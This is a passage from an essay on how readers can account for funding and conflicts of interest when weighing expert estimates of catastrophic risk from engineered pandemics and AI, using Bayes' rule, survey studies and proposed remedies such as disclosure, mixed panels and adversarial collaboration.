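Specialists give higher estimates than generalists of the risk from engineered pandemics, as they do for AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert on biological risks gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. For extinction, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. The gap is about fourfold for the first outcome and a hundredfold for extinction, where the evidence is scarcer. Experts' livelihoods might explain part of the difference, but so might their knowledge of what a determined attacker could do, or the kind of person who chooses to work on these risks.

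In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about a milder event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% per year. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, and fell to 0.4% when they also assumed stronger safeguards on AI and on orders of synthetic DNA.

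Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had. SecureBio, the Open Philanthropy grantee whose staff had worked on the student experiment with chatbots, helped build the test. The 1.5% therefore depends on the experts' judgement, and its relevance today depends on a test built partly by an organisation that works on the danger. No one has shown that the test exaggerates AI's ability, and the virologists who took it did not work for an AI company, but a shared belief could have influenced the result at several points without being noticed.

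These estimates are at least easier to check than estimates of extinction risk, because people would survive to compare them with events. Checking would still be slow, because 20 years without such an epidemic would favour an estimate of 0.3% per year over one of 1.5% by a factor of less than 1.3.

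## How to read an estimate whose author has a stake

Nobody has measured how strongly funding influences estimates of catastrophic risk, but readers still have to decide how to treat an estimate from someone whose salary depends on the subject. Bayes' rule lets them account for that stake without discarding whatever the author knows.

### What one estimate is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is high and an 80% chance that it is low. An independent expert then publishes a high estimate. Experts like this one give a high estimate 80% of the time when the risk really is high, and 20% of the time when it is low. The chance that the risk is high is now:

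(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

Now suppose the expert has a funder who would welcome a high estimate, and that such experts give one 80% of the time when the risk is high and 60% of the time when it is low. The same report now gives:

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

A funded expert is just as likely as an unfunded one to recognise a high risk, but her report of one is weaker evidence because she would probably have written it even if the risk were low.

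The independent report multiplies the odds that the risk is high by 4 (80 / 20), and the funded one multiplies them by 1.33 (80 / 60). About five funded reports would move the reader as far as one independent report, provided the funded experts made their mistakes separately. If they all work together and read the same papers, the fifth report adds very little.

A low estimate from the funded expert counts for more than her high one. It cuts the reader's 20% to about 11%, halving the odds, while her high estimate raises the odds by only a third. A low estimate from the independent expert would count for even more, cutting the 20% to about 6%. The funded expert's low estimate would be more persuasive than the independent expert's only if her funding also made her less likely to miss a high risk. The last column of the table shows the result if she gives a high estimate 95% of the time when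 the risk is high.

| Report | Independent expert (80% and 20%) | Funded expert (80% and 60%) | Funded expert (95% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate | 50% | 25% | 28% |
| Low estimate | 6% | 11% | 3% |

An estimate that goes against its author's interest is sometimes much more believable for that reason. How much more depends on how rarely funded experts give a low estimate when the risk is high.

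The calculation is the same whether a funder influences estimates or selects the people who make them. If a foundation funds only people who would have given high estimates anyway, a reader learns as little from a grantee's high estimate as if the grant had changed the grantee's mind.

A stake is harder to adjust for when its direction is unclear, as with AI companies. Suppose a reader thinks a company's interests are equally likely to push its experts' estimates up or down. If the push is up, the experts give a high estimate 80% of the time when the risk is high and 60% when it is low. If it is down, they give one 40% and 20% of the time. On average, they give a high estimate 60% of the time when the risk is high and 40% when it is low. A high estimate then raises the reader's probability that the risk is high from 20% to 27%, and a low one reduces it to 14%. These small changes seem about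 right for a chief executive's remark in an interview.

### How large the discount should be

The 60% in the example is invented, and real readers seem to apply a smaller discount. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) showed economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings and asked how far they believed each one. They then revealed a randomly chosen conflict of interest and asked how this changed people's trust.

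Trust fell by 28% on average. Barrios and colleagues estimate that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without one, where a paper's worth is its ability to change a reader's prior belief. The discount is larger than the fall in trust because readers already suspect that some authors have conflicts. If readers expect a share *f* of papers to have a conflict, and such papers are worth a fraction *d* less, a simple version of the reasoning is:

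fall in trust = *d* × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* × *d*)

Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review*. With *f* and *d* both at 39%, the formula gives a fall of 28%. An article in ProMarket questions the assumption about how common conflicts are, and the discount depends heavily on it. If readers expected 80% of authors to have a stake, which may be closer to the truth for research on catastrophic risk, the same 28% fall would imply a discount of about 66% rather than 39%.

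In the example, the independent expert's high estimate raised the reader's probability by 30 percentage points. With a discount of 39%, the funded expert's estimate would raise it by about 18 points, to 38%. Bayes' rule gives the same result if funded experts wrongly report a high risk about 32% of the time, instead of 60%. But these discounts come from people's opinions about economics papers, and nobody knows the true rate for catastrophe estimates.

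A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by only 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this small difference fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results. Control over the data mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if the company that supplied the data could review the paper, and rose by 12% if it had waived that right. For an estimate of catastrophic risk, it therefore seems more useful to ask whether the sponsor could see and change the report before publication than to ask how large the grant was.

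### When a financial tie should count

The Society of Toxicology said in 2008 that people should judge research on its scientific merit, regardless of who paid for it. Resnik and Elliott (2013), in *Taking Financial Relationships into Account When Assessing Research*, agree that merit matters but argue that financial influence is often hard to detect in the study itself. The drug trials support their argument, since standard quality checks did not explain why sponsored trials had more favorable results.

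Resnik and Elliott think a financial tie can undermine a study's credibility, leave it unchanged or even enhance it, depending on at least five factors. The table applies these factors to two sources of catastrophe estimates.

| Factor | Institute funded by donors who worry about AI | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have a large financial stake in the outcome? | The institute does; its donors' stake is less clear | Yes, but critics disagree about which answer pays |
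| Does that interest fit with finding the truth? | Partly, since donors waste money if the danger is small | Partly, since a disaster would hurt the company but so would a delay |
| Does anyone involved have a history of biasing research? | Researchers reported private warnings about funding, but no proven case | Meta employees alleged that it hid research on children, which concerns a different risk |
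| Is the research easy to manipulate? | Yes | Yes |
| Does anyone oversee it to limit bias? | Rarely | Rarely |

Because of the second factor, money could make an estimate more credible. An insurer that has to pay for laboratory accidents loses money if it underestimates their probability and loses customers if it overestimates it. Its estimate could deserve more trust than a professor's, because the professor loses nothing by being wrong.

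The fourth factor matters most here, and there is some medical evidence for it. Barrios and colleagues pooled the meta-research in medicine and found that industry-sponsored observational studies had 22.4 times the odds of reporting significant results, but the gap was much smaller for randomised trials. The two kinds of study probably ask different questions, so looser methods can't explain all of this difference. But a catastrophe estimate has a looser method than either, so by this test its author's stake should count heavily.

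### The source and the argument

A reader who discounts an estimate because of who made it is discounting testimony. An argument doesn't need the same discount if the reader can check it. Thorstad's result that a higher constant risk doesn't make it more valuable to reduce this century's risk follows from a few lines of algebra, which would be valid even if an AI company had paid for the proof.

Most catastrophe estimates mix argument with testimony. Carlsmith broke the question into six steps, and anyone can check whether he left one out or counted one twice. His 40% for a particular step is mostly testimony, because none of his arguments shows why it should be 40% rather than 30%. Someone who distrusts Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, could replace all the numbers and keep the six steps, which are the more useful part of the report.

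Fouchier estimated that bird flu would escape from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Readers can reject that figure because he assumed that safeguards never fail together, and still accept his point about vaccinated staff, without considering his motives.

Checking each argument is not enough, because a source can make only valid arguments and still mislead by leaving others out. The tobacco industry's consultants pointed out real biases in the studies of passive smoking, but only those that exaggerated the risk. When an author has a stake, readers should therefore look for the arguments that author would not have made. If the estimate comes from an institute worried about AI, they could read Grace's counterarguments or the sceptical essays that won Open Philanthropy's prizes, and if it comes from an AI company, they could read the institutes' work.

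### Five remedies

Readers can only correct for the bias they suspect. Other remedies are meant to reduce or expose the bias. The table shows which mechanism each remedy acts on and whether anyone who produces catastrophe estimates uses that remedy.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Use in catastrophe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the funding | Neither directly, though readers can allow for both | Partial: many grants are public, but few surveys sort answers by employer |
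| Concealing the sponsor from estimators | Influence | No clear case, though AI Impacts has tested invitations with different logos |
| Mixed panels | Selection | Yes: the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament |
| Adversarial collaboration | Influence, and selection if the sceptics come from outside the field | Yes: a 2024 study by the same institute |
| Publishing every estimate collected | Selection of results | Partial: the reviews of Carlsmith's report |

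### Disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. Disclosure can help only if readers respond to it sensibly, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether doctors respond to it at all.

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave American internists abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs, randomly varying how rigorous each trial was and what the abstract disclosed about its funding. The doctors recognised the better trials but also trusted industry-funded trials less. According to Barrios and colleagues' summary, they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the National Institutes of Health.

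Industry funding lowered the doctors' trust in rigorous and sloppy trials by similar amounts, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). This worried the researchers, who thought rigour should be a main factor in a trial's credibility, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012). But the doctors may have been right, because a trial's rigour does not protect against publication bias.

Two European experiments found no such discount. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists one of four versions of an abstract about an invented antipsychotic, and 395 finished the survey. They rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The same psychiatrists mostly agreed that a drug company can influence study results, giving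 that statement 8.0 out of 10, but they did not apply this general belief to the abstract.

They did apply a different discount, finding the abstract more credible when the new drug did no better than the old one (5.10) than when it did better (4.29). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a trial in which 354 general practitioners read real abstracts of industry-funded trials, with or without the funding and conflicts stated. The trial found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence, but it was too small to detect a modest one.

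Researchers may respond to disclosed conflicts of interest more reliably than practising doctors do. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* reports that after a journal's new policy led authors to disclose a conflict, citations to their earlier articles fell.

A second problem is that disclosure can change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of coins in jars. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and suggest a value to an estimator, who saw it only briefly from a distance. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers did too in one condition, but in the other two they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators learned about this conflict in only one of those two conditions. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for the 147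 students and reports that the jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made advisers exaggerate about twice as much. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so they ended up further from the truth and earned less. Cain suggests that advisers may expect a discount and inflate their number to cancel it, or may feel that a warning makes it fair to mislead.

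The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but only by accident. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average towards the truth, while individual guesses varied widely. A second experiment with 261 people avoided this problem by using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000.

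Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. If so, they would be a poor guide to research on catastrophic risk, where most people seem to believe their own estimates.

The coin-jar experiment is not a perfect guide either. An adviser who inflates a number to offset an expected discount needs to know the true number, and nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe. The feeling that a warning excuses bias could carry over more easily, for example to an institute that lists its donors on the first page and then presents only one side. Disclosure still seems worth having, because readers can't adjust for a stake they don't know about. But they can't tell from a line such as "funded by Coefficient Giving"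 whether to use 60%, 32% or 20% in Bayes' rule.

### Concealing the sponsor

If forensic experts scored offenders differently because they knew which side had hired them, hiding this from them might help. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, recommend a related method, linear sequential unmasking, in which experts work through the evidence before they see information that could bias them. They argue that self-awareness isn't enough to prevent bias. They also cite a systematic review that found few studies of remedies that work, so the case for the method rests mainly on evidence that such information biases experts.

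A survey organiser could easily hide the sponsor from outside respondents until they had answered. This would be harder with the people whose estimates attract most attention, because a researcher at Anthropic, for example, knows who pays her. Hiding the sponsor also doesn't correct for how respondents were selected. A funder that invites only worried people will get high estimates whether or not they know who the funder is.

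### Mixed panels

Mixed panels address selection bias by including people the funder would not have chosen. The 2022 tournament did this, and its results showed a gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates that a panel of experts alone would not have shown.

A panel's combined figure still depends on its mix of funded and unfunded members. In the example of 100 researchers, the forty whom the foundation funded had a mean estimate of 20%, and the sixty it didn't fund all gave 1%. A panel with equal numbers from each group would average 10.5%. That is much closer than either group's mean to the mean for all 100, which is 8.6%, but the organiser could only get it exactly right by knowing to mix the groups 40 to 60. It is therefore better to publish each group's figures separately, as the tournament did. AI Impacts avoids the problem by inviting everyone who has published in certain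 places.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. This limits the influence of a stake because an opponent checks every convenient choice of definition or reference class. Lipsitch and Fouchier, for instance, could have agreed on which laboratory records would show how often safeguards fail together, instead of each publishing a calculation from his preferred starting point.

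The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), using 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

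The study mostly failed to bring the two sides to agreement. It did show that they don't disagree just because one side hasn't heard the other's arguments. A stake in the answer could explain why people don't change their estimates, but so could deep differences in how they think about unprecedented events, and the study can't separate these explanations. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, whose careers don't depend on AI being safe, so a stake seems a poor explanation for their side at least.

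### Publishing every estimate

Preregistration lets outsiders notice when a company has buried a trial. The equivalent for expert surveys would be for organisers to announce in advance whom they will ask and the exact questions, then publish every answer. This would stop a sponsor from commissioning several surveys and releasing only the one it likes, or from choosing between the mean and the median after seeing both.

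Open Philanthropy came close to full disclosure with Carlsmith's report. Readers can calculate any average they like from the twelve published reviews, and they know that a thirteenth exists, which is more than most surveys reveal. The Summit on Existential Security published answers only from attendees who agreed to share them, so the published median could differ from the median of everyone who answered.

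Publication doesn't add the estimates of people who were never asked. In the example, the sixty researchers the foundation didn't fund would still be missing. To include them, the organisers would have to define the group before any funder had selected from it, for example as everyone who had taken a graduate course on the subject ten years earlier, and then find those who had left the field. No survey of catastrophe estimates appears to have done this.
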